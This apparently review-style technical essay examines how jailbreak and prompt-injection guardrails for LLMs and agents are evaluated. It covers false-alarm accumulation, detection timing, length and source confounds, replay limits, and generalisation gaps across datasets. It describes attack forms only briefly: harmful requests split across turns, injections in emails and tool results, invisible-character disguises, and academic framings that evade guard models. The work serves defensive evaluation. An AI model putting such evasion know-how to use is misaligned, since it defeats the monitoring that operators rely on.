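*Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* (Hu, Salih and colleagues, 2026) defines the score of a conversation so far as *p*ₜ, the estimated probability of a jailbreak given the first *t* messages. A live guardrail can only calculate *p*ₜ, because the later messages don't exist yet. A score for the finished conversation suits an operator who reviews logs afterwards.

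A tester can't just copy the label of a finished conversation to each of its turns. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik, 2026) studies attacks in which every message looks low-risk on its own but the combination is harmful, such as a forbidden request split into several innocent-looking questions. The paper's test set, CRA-Bench, marks the turn at which each attack begins, which for a split request is the first fragment. At that point the conversation may look just like one from a user with an innocent interest, so a guardrail that flagged it would also flag that user. The marked turn is useful for measuring how long an attack ran before the guardrail detected it, but it is too early to serve as a deadline for detection.

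Papers also count turns differently, so the meaning of FPR per turn varies. Mishra and colleagues count only user messages, so their eight-turn conversations contain 16 messages.

### How false alarms add up

The simplest rule is to flag a conversation if the guardrail flags any of its turns. If the guardrail wrongly flags a share *p* of harmless turns and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in *n* turns is:

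Conversation FPR = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If a guardrail has a false positive rate (FPR) of 1% per turn, errors are independent, and one flagged turn flags the whole conversation, it will wrongly flag about 18% of benign 20-turn conversations and 39% of 50-turn ones. Keeping the rate at 1% over 20 turns would require an FPR of about 0.05% per turn. At that FPR, even the best detector that Jacob and colleagues trained missed more than half of the attacks.

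Errors within a conversation usually aren't independent, because its turns share a user, subject and vocabulary. Suppose a guardrail raises 200 false alarms in 1,000 harmless conversations of 20 turns each, which is 1% of turns. If the alarms fall at random, they affect about 182 conversations. If they all fall in 20 conversations about computer security, ten in each, the conversation FPR is only 2%, but those 20 users can hardly use the service. A guardrail that reads the conversation so far tends to make clustered errors, because a message that triggers it once remains in its input for every later turn.

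Misses are also correlated. If a guardrail catches 30% of an attacker's messages and its errors are independent, it has an 83% chance of catching at least one message out of five. But an attacker whose wording gets through the first time will probably keep using it, so the real chance may be much lower.

The formula is therefore useful as a warning about long conversations, but it is a poor way to estimate the rate. A tester can measure the rate directly by taking the highest score in each harmless validation conversation and setting the threshold so that only the tolerated share of these scores exceeds it. This accounts for the correlation automatically, provided the validation conversations are about as long as those in the service.

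### Time to detection

Hu and colleagues define the first alarm as the earliest turn at which the score reaches the threshold *τ*:

*t*\* = min{*t* : *p*ₜ ≥ *τ*}

If the score never reaches the threshold, *t*\* is infinite. To judge whether the alarm was useful, the tester also needs to know *h*, the turn in which harm first occurs, for example through a reply with forbidden instructions or a tool call that sends out private data. An alarm can prevent the harm when *t*\* ≤ *h* if the system holds each message until the guardrail has checked it, but only when *t*\* < *h* if the guardrail checks messages after delivery.

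In the following invented test, two guardrails check four attacks, and the system holds each message until the verdict:

| Attack | Harm occurs at turn | Guardrail A flags turn | Guardrail B flags turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 5 | 8 |
| 2 | 6 | 6 | 7 |
| 3 | 10 | 3 | 10 |
| 4 | 4 | Never | 6 |

Guardrail B detects the attacks in all four conversations and guardrail A in only three, but A flags all three in time and B flags only one in time. B's late alarms did not prevent anything, though the operator can still use them to suspend the account or warn whoever is affected. A detection rate for finished conversations counts these late alarms the same as timely ones.

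An alarm can mean that a system blocked a harmful reply or only that it found one afterwards. In *SpecGuard*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a monitor that checks conversations against written rules, such as a rule against detailed help with a harmful request. In runtime mode, the system holds each reply in a private buffer and releases it only if no rule matches. In audit mode, the monitor replays a finished conversation and records the first match. If the first match is on a harmful reply, the user never sees it in runtime mode but has already read it in audit mode.

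An average time to detection can also mislead, because it usually leaves out the attacks the guardrail never flagged. A guardrail that caught only blatant attacks, all in the first message, would have an excellent average. Li and colleagues avoid this by plotting the share of all attacks detected by each point in the conversation, so the curve ends at the overall detection rate. The curve doesn't show how many alarms came before the harm, because it doesn't mark when the harm occurred.

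Mishra and colleagues report a time to detection of 1.83 turns for one of their detectors, but define the measure inconsistently. One passage defines it as the number of turns remaining before the attack begins, and another as the number remaining before the conversation ends. Under both definitions a larger number means an earlier alarm, although the name suggests the opposite. Neither definition measures when the alarm came relative to the harm.

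Hu and colleagues remove the model's final reply before their detector scores a conversation, so an alarm comes in time if the harm is in that reply, but too late if it was in an earlier one. Their main results don't distinguish the two cases.

### When length gives the answer away

Conversations with attacks often differ from harmless ones in ways unrelated to harm. Mishra and colleagues found an extreme case in a public collection of 1,800 conversations based on CoSafe, a dataset of multi-turn attacks. All 750 conversations in the positive class have three user turns, and all 1,050 in the negative class have one, so counting user turns separates the classes perfectly (AUROC 1.0).

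The negative class also contains many direct attacks made in a single message, so the labels distinguish gradual attacks from direct ones. GPT-4o-mini read the full conversations and had an AUROC of only 0.659, perhaps partly because it recognised the direct attacks as harmful. A tester using this data would rank it below a turn counter.

A threshold tuned on such data can fail completely on other data. Mishra and colleagues set a threshold for a simple score that combines topic drift, the amount of sensitive information disclosed and any decline in refusals. On the CoSafe data, the score detected about 90% of the positive class and flagged none of the negative class. At the same threshold, it flagged all 120 harmless conversations in a sample from ShareGPT, a collection of chats that users shared publicly.

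A length-only baseline can reveal this kind of problem. The tester scores each conversation by its number of turns, calculates the AUROC and publishes it next to the guardrail's. The further this AUROC is from 0.5, in either direction, the better length alone separates attacks from harmless conversations. The same check is worth running with the number of words. If length separates the classes, the tester can compare attacks only with harmless conversations of the same length. The CoSafe data doesn't allow this, because none of its attacks has the same length as a harmless conversation.

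Hu and colleagues tested their detector on 14,038 conversations with between 2 and 102 turns. It caught 92.1% of jailbreaks with a false positive rate of 2.8%. The detector gave late turns far more weight in jailbreaks than in safe conversations, up to 16 times as much at turn 21. Hu and colleagues interpret this as the detector learning to recognise escalation, but the same pattern could appear if the jailbreaks were simply longer, since a conversation of eight turns has no turn 21. A length-only baseline would help to show how much of the result depends on length, but they give none with their main results.

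The relation between conversation length and attacks may be partly real, since people who gradually wear down a model's refusals need several turns. In a small sample from WildChat, Mishra and colleagues found that turn count alone distinguished 59 escalating conversations from 59 harmless ones with an AUROC of 0.68. But a moderation tool chose the escalating conversations, and if a tool checks every message, a longer conversation is more likely to be flagged by mistake, whether the tool is labeling the data or acting as a guardrail.

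### Matching the length is not enough

CRA-Bench avoids the length problem by giving every conversation eight user turns and pairing attacks with harmless conversations on similar topics. Its largest version has 2,000 conversations generated from templates that GPT-4o-mini had paraphrased. Mishra and colleagues also built a second test from 750 CoSafe attacks, which they describe as human-written, and 222 harmless ShareGPT conversations, all with three user turns. Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard, in versions with 1 billion and 0.6 billion parameters, read each conversation in full:

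| Detector | AUROC, generated conversations | AUROC, CoSafe and ShareGPT | FPR at 90% detection, CoSafe and ShareGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.996 | 0.695 | 100% |
| Qwen3Guard | 0.992 | 0.997 | 100% |
| Simple combined score | 0.523 | 0.063 | 98.7% |

Llama Guard 3's near-perfect result on the generated conversations was a poor guide to its result on the second test. But the second test also has a problem, because all the attacks come from one source and all the harmless conversations from another. The simple score had an AUROC of 0.063, so reversing it would give 0.937, slightly better than the 0.929 of the best detector that Mishra and colleagues trained. They attribute a similar reversal in a smaller version of this test to the wider range of topics in ShareGPT conversations. A detector could therefore do well by treating a conversation that covers few topics as an attack,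 without recognising harm.

Qwen3Guard's two figures on the second test also contradict each other. If every harmless conversation scores above the threshold that catches 90% of attacks, then about a tenth of the attacks score no higher than the lowest-scoring harmless conversation, so the AUROC can't exceed about 0.95. Either at least one figure is wrong or the two come from different scores. The AUROC of 0.997 may still be right, but until somebody resolves the contradiction, it is weak evidence that Qwen3Guard would work at a usable threshold.

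The generated conversations also had a giveaway, at least in the first version, which covered three kinds of attack. A measure of topic drift separated attacks from harmless conversations almost perfectly, with AUROCs of 0.992, 1.000 and 0.000 on the three kinds. The 0.000 means that the harmless conversations scored higher than the attacks. In that group, the harmless conversations were about historical figures such as Marie Curie, while the attacks sought information about invented people. A detector trained on CRA-Bench could learn this difference, but Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard weren't trained on it.

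These results also don't show that a guardrail needs to read the whole conversation. Mishra and colleagues didn't run Llama Guard 3 or Qwen3Guard on one message at a time, and their turn-level baselines measure topic drift, not harm. Some of the generated attacks may contain a message that either guardrail would have flagged without the rest of the conversation.

### Does reading the history help?

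Li and colleagues report large gains for SpecGuard over four guard models on 10,075 dialogues in three test sets. The rival in each row is the one with the highest F1:

| Test set | Dialogues | Best rival: detection rate | Best rival: FPR | SpecGuard: detection rate | SpecGuard: FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDialBench, Chinese | 3,602 | 62.7% (GuardReasoner) | 3.0% | 98.4% | 2.8% |
| SafeDialBench, English | 3,639 | 48.8% (WildGuard) | 0.9% | 96.9% | 10.7% |
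| SafeMTData | 2,834 | 58.3% (GuardReasoner) | 6.5% | 90.7% | 3.6% |

Li and colleagues call the inputs identical because every system received the same exchanges in the same order, but only SpecGuard kept track of earlier exchanges. The four guard models judged each exchange alone, and an alarm on any exchange counted as an alarm for the dialogue. If a user writes "do the same for the second one", a guard model that receives only this exchange may lack the context to interpret it. Because the guard models had less information, the comparison can't show how much of SpecGuard's advantage comes from its rules and how much from the history. A fairer test would also run each guard model on the conversation so far.

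An internal comparison partly shows how much SpecGuard gains from conversation history. Four of SpecGuard's rules apply within one exchange, and six connect neighbouring exchanges. With only the first four, its F1 was 0.975, 0.899 and 0.877 on the three test sets, already well above the best rivals' 0.759, 0.652 and 0.717. Adding the other six raised it to 0.981, 0.942 and 0.939, and on SafeMTData they caught 184 more attacks with only five more false alarms. The six rules clearly help, but they account for a minority of SpecGuard's lead. The comparison doesn't remove the history completely, since at least one of the first four rules checks whether the earlier conversation concerned something harmful.

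The AUCs that Li and colleagues report for rival guardrails on SafeMTData are unreliable. WildGuard's verdicts caught 53.9% of attacks at an FPR of 2.2%. The detection rate can't fall as the FPR rises, so any ROC curve through that point has an area of at least 0.978 × 0.539, or 0.527, but the reported AUC is 0.444. For GuardReasoner, the minimum is 0.545 and the reported AUC is 0.342. The AUCs must come from different scores than the verdicts, so they are weak evidence of how well the verdicts separate the two classes.

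Hu and colleagues provide a better-controlled comparison. They encoded each turn in the same way, then either averaged the results or passed them to a second network that could compare turns and use their order. The averaging version caught 75.6% of jailbreaks with an FPR of 4.6%, while the full detector, which used the second network, caught 92.1% with an FPR of 2.8%. Part of the gain may come from the full detector's greater capacity to learn, but both versions had access to every turn.

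Giving a model more of the conversation doesn't guarantee better detection. In the same study, Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters caught 36.2% of jailbreaks at an FPR of 3.4% when it read only the last four turns. In another baseline, the same model examined the full conversation from three angles and took a majority vote, catching 37.0% at an FPR of 3.2%. The prompts also differed, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of length, but the model still missed most jailbreaks when it had the full conversation.

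### Steps and traces

Scoring each step of an agent trace tests whether the guardrail flags the right action, while giving the whole trace one score does not. Suppose an agent makes 12 tool calls and the ninth sends customer records to a stranger. A guardrail flags the fourth call, a harmless calendar search, and passes the ninth. This counts as a catch when the whole trace is scored, but as one false alarm and one miss when each step is scored.

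*ToolSafe* introduced TS-Bench, which scores individual steps to test whether a guardrail recognises an unsafe call before it runs. *ATBench* (2026) puts a complete trace in one prompt, and the judge gives a verdict on the whole trace. A good score on complete traces shows that a guardrail could be useful for reviewing past activity, but not that it could have stopped the agent in time.

Accuracy per step can be high even for a guardrail that never flags anything. *EMBGuard* (2026) tests a guardrail for robots and other physical agents on traces that each contain exactly one risky step, and it scores every step as a separate item. If the traces had ten steps, a guardrail that flagged nothing would be right on 90% of them. Testers also can't measure FPR per trace on this data, because every trace contains a risk. They need harmless traces too, and should report how many of those the guardrail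 would interrupt.

The right step to label isn't always obvious. *Benchmarks for Trajectory Safety Evaluation and Diagnosis in OpenClaw and Codex* describes risks that enter a trace early, in a tool description or a result, and become dangerous only when the agent later takes a sensitive action.

*Causal Detection of Multi-Step LLM Agent Attacks* describes attacks in which each action is legitimate in isolation and the malicious intent emerges only after the whole workflow is complete. If that is strictly true of an attack, a guardrail can detect it but not prevent it. In many cases, though, one step completes the harm. For example, reading a customer file and sending an email may each be fine, but emailing the file is not. The label for that step has to reflect the earlier steps, and the guardrail needs them as input too.

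In *TraceSafe*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) edited harmless traces to build a test with precise step labels. Five models solved tasks from a public test of tool use, and the researchers kept only the traces in which every call was correct. For each step, a program checked which of 12 kinds of risk could plausibly occur there, then inserted a risk and cut the trace off at that point. The researchers tested 13 general language models and seven specialised guardrails on the resulting benchmark, TraceSafe-Bench, which has over 1,000 traces.

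The general models consistently did better than the specialised guardrails. Performance correlated strongly (0.79) with skill at handling structured data and hardly at all with resistance to jailbreaks. Accuracy also held up in longer traces. The specialised guardrails did worse partly because seven of the 12 risks are technical faults, such as a call to an outdated tool or a missing data type, which filters for harmful content aren't designed to flag. Results for the two kinds of prompt injection and the three kinds of data leak are more relevant to an operator worried about attacks.

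### Attacks that the agent resisted

A trace can contain an injection that had no effect. Suppose an agent writing a summary reads an email with an instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger, but ignores the instruction and finishes the summary. An input guardrail should flag the email, but a guardrail that checks actions has nothing to flag. If the trace has only one label, one of these guardrails will be scored as wrong even when both behave correctly.

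Published tests score resisted attacks differently. *Benchmarks for Trajectory Safety Evaluation and Diagnosis in OpenClaw and Codex* (2026) counts a trace as safe if the agent noticed the risk and handled it properly. Chen and colleagues count any call to a tool whose description contains a malicious instruction as a violation, apparently even if the agent doesn't follow the instruction. SafeMTData, one of the sets that Li and colleagues used, counts a whole attack as positive even when the model's last reply is a refusal. Separate labels for "attack present" and "attack succeeded" would let a tester score both kinds of guardrail on the same traces. Results for resisted attacks should also be reported separately, since they show whether a guardrail reacts to the attempted attack or to the harm it causes.

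The 200 traces in the BELLS dataset of Dorn and colleagues come from MACHIAVELLI, a collection of text-adventure games. The labels record only whether the agent's prompt steered it towards unethical behaviour. A simple baseline detector reached an AUPRC (the area under the curve of precision against detection rate) of 0.97, while random guessing would score about 0.5 because half of the traces are positive.

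The score of 0.97 is best read as a measure of how well the baseline infers the hidden prompt, not how well it recognises harmful actions. An agent told to behave badly may never get the opportunity, and an agent without that instruction may still lie or steal to win the game. The steered agents may also write differently, for instance by mentioning their aims when they explain a choice, and the baseline could rely on that. Labelling each action by its effect in the game would make it possible to test whether the baseline recognises harmful actions.

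### The replay problem

Testers who replay a recorded conversation assume that the guardrail wouldn't have changed it. If the guardrail had blocked turn 3, the recorded turns 4 to 20 would not have happened. A tester who keeps scoring after turn 3 will count catches, misses and false alarms on messages that nobody would have sent.

For a guardrail that blocks, the tester should stop at the first flag. The record is valid up to that point because the guardrail has not yet changed the conversation. If the guardrail only logs its flags for later review, the whole record is valid.

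If a conversation was recorded while another guardrail was running, the log contains no reply to any message that guardrail blocked. If a new guardrail passes one of those messages, an evaluator can't tell from the log whether this would have led to serious harm or none.

Within these limits, replay can measure how many harmless conversations a guardrail would interrupt, how many attacks it would flag before the harm occurs, and how it classifies each agent step given the recorded history. Replay is also cheap and repeatable, and it tests competing guardrails on the same material. Chen and colleagues chose fixed traces to test the guardrail rather than the agent.

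Replay can't measure what happens after a block. An agent might find a safe way to finish its task, give up, or try the same harmful action with another tool. A customer who receives a false alarm might rephrase the question or leave. The share of attacks flagged in time is therefore an upper limit on the share that the guardrail's blocks would have prevented. The tester has to run the system live in a simulated environment to measure how much harm remains or how many tasks the agent still completes. StepGuard's reported effects on attack success and task performance are results of this kind.

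A tester can combine the two methods by replaying each trace up to the first flag and then letting the agent continue live. *EMBGuard* similarly starts the agent at the recorded risky step to study how the guardrail's mistakes affect the agent's behaviour. Only flagged traces need a live continuation, which saves computation, but each needs several runs because the agent may act differently every time. The tester also has to restore the files, accounts and web pages to their state at the flagged step, which may be impossible for a trace recorded on real services.

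For conversations, another language model can play the user after a guardrail block. This is reasonable for a customer with a simple question, whose next message is fairly predictable, but much less reliable for an attacker, who may respond to the block with a new approach.

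## Why do detection rates fall on attacks unlike the training data?

A guardrail learns whatever separates attacks from harmless texts in its training data. Some of these differences hold for attacks in general, while others exist only in that collection. Both kinds help it detect attacks from the same collection, so a test on those attacks will overestimate its detection rate on attacks from elsewhere. Researchers use the term "distribution shift" for a difference between the training data and the data a guardrail later receives.

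Data unlike the training data can also raise the rate of false alarms. Protect AI's *Model Card for deberta-v3-base-prompt-injection-v2* reports that the company's injection detector had an accuracy of 99.93% on the developers' evaluation set and 95.25% on 20,000 prompts from datasets it wasn't trained on. The detection rate barely changed (from 99.94% to 99.74%), but precision fell from 99.92% to 91.59%, which implies that the FPR rose from about 0.1% to about 9%. Detection probably held up because the new datasets contained familiar kinds of attack. When Fomin ran the same detector on indirect injections, it caught only 8%.

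### Copies, templates and recognisable sources

The simplest reason for an inflated detection rate is contamination, meaning the training data contains test items or near-copies of them. A detector that has memorised an item can label it correctly without having learned anything about attacks in general.

Test sets often contain exact copies of training examples because developers and testers use the same public datasets. Biswas found no near-duplicates between the datasets in his test, but he did not compare them with the detectors' training data. The model card for ProtectAI's detector lists one of these datasets, a public set of labelled jailbreaks, as training data. Biswas does describe this set as close to familiar data, but the detector's result on it is weak evidence of how well it detects jailbreaks it has never seen.

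Near-copies are harder to find than exact copies. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025) disguises prompts by inserting about one invisible character for every 50 visible ones. A person would see no change, but a search for exact matches would treat the result as a new prompt. Paraphrases and translations are even harder to match because they change the words.

Two attacks can also share a template but make different requests, or make the same request with different text around it. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) examines a public release of twelve families of jailbreaks. In one family, the prompts all contain the same request and differ mainly in the string of characters added at the end. The researchers therefore built a second version of that family, with 850 different harmful requests in the same template. This version can show whether a detector recognises the attack when the request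 changes, but not whether it would recognise another template.

Text can share a style even without a common template, particularly if one language model wrote all of it. This may explain why Shire and Kim's extra training examples hardly reduced false alarms on prompts from other sources. Collections that people wrote also have recurring phrasing, such as the commands used for harmful requests in AdvBench. *False Sense of Security* (2025) found that probes learn such phrasing, along with words that often occur in harmful prompts. In one configuration, a probe trained with Dolly as its harmless data had an accuracy of 100% on the original AdvBench prompts and 27.5% on cleaned versions that controlled for these patterns. On JailbreakBench, another collection of harmful requests, accuracy fell from 99.3% to 18.0%.

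The least obvious problem is that a detector can recognise which dataset an item came from, even without copied items or shared attack templates. For example, every Mosscap item in Fomin's benchmark starts with the same system prompt about a secret password and is labelled malicious. A detector that recognised this prompt could label all 10,000 or so items correctly without using the player's message.

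When a dataset contains only attacks or only harmless texts, a classifier can label its samples correctly just by recognizing their source. In Fomin's benchmark, 61% of the samples come from such datasets. A classifier given only the source of each sample, and not the prompt, would be right about 90% of the time if it always chose the more common label in that sample's dataset. If it instead scored each sample by the share of attacks in its dataset, its AUC would be about 0.97. By the usual standards, it would look like a good detector.

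### Leaving out one dataset at a time

Fomin, of the security company Zenity, measured how much scores fall when the data comes from a new source. The benchmark has 18 datasets (105,000 samples), but the results count 17 because Fomin merged the small Gandalf set with Mosscap. Fomin trained probes on the activations of four open models. The main probe is a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of activations into a probability. It uses activations from the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B at the end of the user's message.

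Standard five-fold cross-validation divides all the samples at random into five parts, trains on four of them, tests on the fifth and repeats this until each part has served as the test. Samples from every dataset then appear on both sides of the split. Leave-one-dataset-out (LODO) testing instead trains on all datasets but one and tests on the one left out, repeating this for each dataset:

LODOᵢ = Metric(*f*₋ᵢ, *D*ᵢ)

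Here *D*ᵢ is the dataset left out and *f*₋ᵢ is the classifier trained on all the others. The metric can be accuracy for a single dataset, or AUC over the pooled scores from all of them. The method was already established in other areas of machine learning, and Fomin applied it to datasets of prompt attacks:

| Model whose activations the probe reads | AUC, cross-validation | AUC, LODO | Gap in points |
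|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 | 8.4 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 | 8.0 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 | 15.4 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 | 16.5 |

All four probes look almost perfect under cross-validation, so that test would not have revealed that the Qwen probes transfer much less well. A separate test set doesn't help if it comes from the same sources. On the official test splits that six of the datasets provide, the Llama probe had an AUC of 0.997. Its accuracy on each of them was:

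| Dataset | Accuracy, official test split | Accuracy, LODO | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosscap | 99.5% | 79.4% | 20.1 |
| Jayavibhav | 94.5% | 69.1% | 25.4 |
| Qualifire | 95.8% | 77.8% | 18.0 |
| Enron | 99.2% | 82.6% | 16.6 |
| SafeGuard | 97.9% | 96.7% | 1.2 |
| Deepset | 80.2% | 77.7% | 2.5 |

Enron contains only harmless emails, so its gap consists entirely of false alarms. The FPR was 0.8% when the probe's training data included other Enron emails and 17.4% when it didn't. This is probably because, without Enron, most of the emails left in the training data carry injections, so the probe learned to associate email with injections. On Dolly's ordinary instructions, the FPR under LODO was only 0.4%.

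Results on the left-out attacks vary just as widely. AdvBench and HarmBench are both lists of harmful requests, but the Llama probe caught 90.8% of the first and 42.8% of the second. It caught 98.9% of the tool-result injections in InjecAgent, while the probe on Qwen-3.5-2B caught none. On BIPIA, the Llama probe's accuracy was 63.1%. Flagging every sample would have been 95.3% accurate, because 95.3% of the samples are attacks.

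Attacks described as "unseen" can differ widely in how new they are to a detector, because a left-out dataset may still resemble the data that remains in training. When Fomin left out AdvBench and HarmBench together, accuracy on the two fell from 71.1% to 44.6%, so training on each had helped the probe detect the other. Leaving out all the jailbreak datasets or all the indirect injections changed accuracy by only about one point. *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks* (2025) held out one type of jailbreak at a time. Detection was nearly perfect for three types from the same group, because the training data still contained related types. Detection fell most on appeals to ethics, the type least like the others. The amount of training data also differed between these tests, which explains part of the variation.

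### How much of the gap comes from recognising the source?

Fomin trained another classifier to identify the dataset a sample came from. It was right 96.6% of the time, compared with 5.6% for random guessing among 18 datasets. That classifier used features from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activations into features that ideally each stand for one concept. Accuracy was 89.1% with the raw activations, which the main probe uses. Those activations therefore contain strong signs of the source, but this doesn't prove that the probe relies on them.

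To find out whether classifiers do rely on them, Fomin compared the weight a classifier gives each feature with its weight after leaving out a dataset:

Retention = the lowest value, over all left-out datasets, of (weight without that dataset / weight with all datasets)

Fomin counts a feature as a shortcut if its retention is below 0.5. Of the 50 most heavily weighted features for Llama-3.1-8B, 14 (28%) were shortcuts. The share was 44% for Gemma-3-27B. These figures depend on the cut-off, and the Llama share ranges from 14% to 56% for cut-offs between 0.3 and 0.7.

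A feature can also have low retention because it represents a real kind of attack that only one dataset contains. Mosscap, which supplies all the password-extraction attacks, accounts for six of the Llama shortcuts. Some of these features may respond to attempts to extract a password, which a detector should learn to recognize. Leaving out Mosscap removes both the cues that identify the dataset and the only examples of password extraction, so we can't tell which loss contributed more to the drop from 99.5% to 79.4%.

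Deleting the shortcut features barely changed the results. Mean AUC went from 0.867 to 0.866, and Fomin therefore doesn't claim that the shortcuts cause the gap. However, this test was not well suited to finding such an effect. Fomin averaged the AUC over datasets that contain both classes, and each of those AUCs compares attacks with harmless samples from the same dataset. A feature that only identifies the source would be present in both, so it could hardly affect the comparison. (The main text calls this figure a pooled AUC, but the appendix makes clear that it is an average over datasets.)

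Seven remedies also failed to close the gap:

| Remedy | Change in the overall LODO result, in points |
|---|---|
| Training against a second classifier that tries to identify the dataset | +0.4 |
| Removing the 16 directions in the activations that best identify the dataset | −1.75 |
| Weighting samples by the inverse of their dataset's size | −1.0 |
| Weighting them by the inverse square root of its size | −0.5 |
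| Balancing the categories of attack | −0.8 |
| Balancing attacks and harmless samples | 0.0 within datasets, −0.1 overall |
| Deleting shortcut features, on Gemma-3-27B | +0.7 |

These changes appear to be in accuracy, while the 8.4-point gap is in AUC, so they aren't directly comparable. The original probe's data already balanced attacks and harmless samples, so balancing them is a weak test as a remedy. Still, it is striking that none of the seven remedies produced a substantial overall gain.

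Removing the directions that identify the dataset raised accuracy on LLMail-Inject by 21.4 points and lowered it on InjecAgent by 34.4. Removing 16 random directions had almost no effect. Fomin concludes that the features that identify a dataset partly overlap with those that identify an attack. This overlap is unavoidable in this benchmark because the source of most samples determines their label, so discarding information about the source also discards some information about the label. Collecting harmless items in the same format as the attacks, such as tool results without injections, seems more promising than adjusting the probe afterwards.

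The size of the gap is also uncertain because the pooled LODO score combines 17 classifiers, whose scores may not be on the same scale. Suppose one classifier gives an attack 0.9 and a harmless item 0.6, and another gives an attack 0.5 and a harmless item 0.1. Each ranks its own pair correctly, so each has an AUC of 1. When the scores are pooled, the second attack ranks below the first harmless item, so the AUC is only 0.75. Cross-validation also pools scores from five classifiers, but their training data is nearly the same. Scale differences are probably large under LODO, since the best threshold ranged from 0.01 on BIPIA and Deepset to 0.73 on Jayavibhav. These differences would still be a problem for an operator who has to choose one threshold, but they are a calibration problem and don't mean that the probe has failed to recognise attacks.

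The accuracy figures do not depend on the pooled ranking, but the two columns use different samples. For Mosscap, the official test split has 27,728 samples, while the LODO figure comes from 10,114 samples in the benchmark. This difference could shift the gaps by a few points but is unlikely to explain gaps of 16 to 25 points. The 2.5-point gap for Deepset could easily be chance, since its test split has only 116 samples.

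Accuracy also fell on datasets that mix attacks and harmless texts, by an average of 12.5 points across five of them. This supports Fomin's conclusion better than the pooled AUC does. The probe can't separate the classes within these datasets just by recognising the source, so it must have learned other regularities that don't transfer, or the datasets must disagree about what counts as an attack. Fomin also reports an average drop of 41.1 points with BIPIA included, but this can't describe the same probe. Its LODO accuracy on BIPIA was 63.1%, so the drop there can't exceed 36.9 points and the average can't exceed about 21.

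LODO may be too lenient on harmless texts. Fomin found that 10.5% of the data were exact duplicates across datasets, all of them harmless prompts. Leaving out Dolly doesn't remove a Dolly prompt that also occurs in another dataset, so some leakage can remain, although Fomin writes that LODO eliminates it. The study gives good evidence that cross-validation overstates performance on new sources, and weaker evidence about why. The 8.4 points are specific to these datasets and this probe, so a tester can't simply subtract them from another detector's score.

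### Public prompts and new ones

Young tested finished guard models for a similar drop by comparing their accuracy on 1,300 prompts from public collections with their accuracy on 145 new prompts written for the study. Qwen3Guard scored 91.0% on the public prompts and 33.8% on the new ones, a gap of 57.2 points. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B had the smallest gap, 6.5 points, and Young suggests that models with small gaps may be the better choice where operators expect new attacks.

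The paper reports a test set of 1,445 prompts, but the sources it lists add up to 1,545, because the harmless prompts total 610, not the printed 510. The breakdown of errors by category suggests that the 100 harmless prompts from JailbreakBench were not used in the test. If so, the public part has 800 harmful and 500 harmless prompts, and the new part has 135 harmful and 10 harmless.

Harmless prompts then make up 38% of the public part but only 7% of the new one. This distorts the comparison, because accuracy counts both harmless and harmful prompts. A guardrail that passed everything would score 38% on the public prompts and 7% on the new ones, a gap of 31 points, even though it treated every prompt the same way.

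The published figures allow an estimate for harmful prompts alone, assuming that each guardrail did as well on the 10 new harmless prompts as on the other harmless ones:

| Guardrail | Published gap in accuracy | Estimated detection, public prompts | Estimated detection, new prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 57.2 points | 91% | 30% |
| WildGuard-7B | 45.6 points | 84% | 38% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 37.9 points | 83% | 44% |
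| Llama Guard 3, 8B | 26.2 points | 22% | 19% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 6.5 points | 50% | 49% |

The change of mix explains nearly all of the gap for Llama Guard 3 and none of it for Qwen3Guard. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B's small gap does not show that it works well, since it caught only about half of the harmful prompts in either part. Flagging half of all prompts at random would produce no gap. Young's recommendation to use generalisation as the main measure therefore needs a minimum standard of performance alongside it.

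Young offers contamination as one possible explanation for the drop, but acknowledges that the test can't prove it. The small number of new prompts gives a margin of error of about 8 points, far too little to account for the 60-point fall. A more serious alternative is that the new prompts differ in kind from the public ones. More than half of them use one of two framings, academic research or business, and Young wrote them expecting such framings to work. The public collections contain many blunt requests, such as one for a phishing email that steals banking details.

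Some of the new prompts are so subtle that it isn't clear a guardrail should flag them. One asks for a refund after the deadline because the customer's grandmother has died. Another asks which household chemicals people should never mix. It is one of 10 "boundary cases", which the paper's error table counts as misses when a guardrail allows them. A harmful-content filter that allows these questions is probably following its own policy correctly. The annotators agreed closely on the labels (κ = 0.89), but that shows only that they applied Young's policy consistently.

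Results on the public prompts also suggest that difficulty matters. Across all the models, 7.8% to 24.4% of harmful prompts went undetected in the JailbreakBench categories, about 45% in two collections of older jailbreaks, and 73.8% to 87.8% in the five hardest new categories. The older jailbreaks had been public for years and could easily have been in the training data, yet the models missed almost half of them.

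Contamination may still have helped Qwen3Guard on the public prompts. A better test would add new prompts that match the public ones in subject, directness and disguise. If Qwen3Guard caught about 90% of these, differences in difficulty and policy would explain most of the original drop. If it caught far fewer, familiarity with the public collections would be the more likely cause.

### A score of zero on JailbreakBench

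In *GuardNet*, Neves, Cruz Filho and colleagues (2026) make the stronger claim that ProtectAI's detector had memorised material in their private benchmark and completely failed to generalise to later attacks. Their evidence is that the detector had an F1 of 1.000 on that benchmark and 0.000 on the 200 "behaviours" of JailbreakBench. Most of them work at the company Quickium, and the paper presents their own guardrail, GuardNet.

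However, the two tests measure different skills. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) describes JailbreakBench as a set of harmful and harmless prompts on similar themes. The harmful behaviours are plain requests, like the one for a phishing email, and contain no attempt to replace a model's instructions. ProtectAI's detector is designed to detect such attempts. Its model card describes it as an injection detector that "does not detect jailbreak attacks", so there is even less reason to expect it to flag undisguised harmful requests.

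Fomin's results support this explanation. The same detector flagged 0% of plain harmful requests, but 73.6% of jailbreaks and 100% of attempts to extract a password. If the detector had only memorised its training data, its detection rates would be unlikely to differ so clearly by type of attack. On JailbreakBench it flagged none of the harmful requests and 1% of the harmless ones, as one would expect if it found no injections in either.

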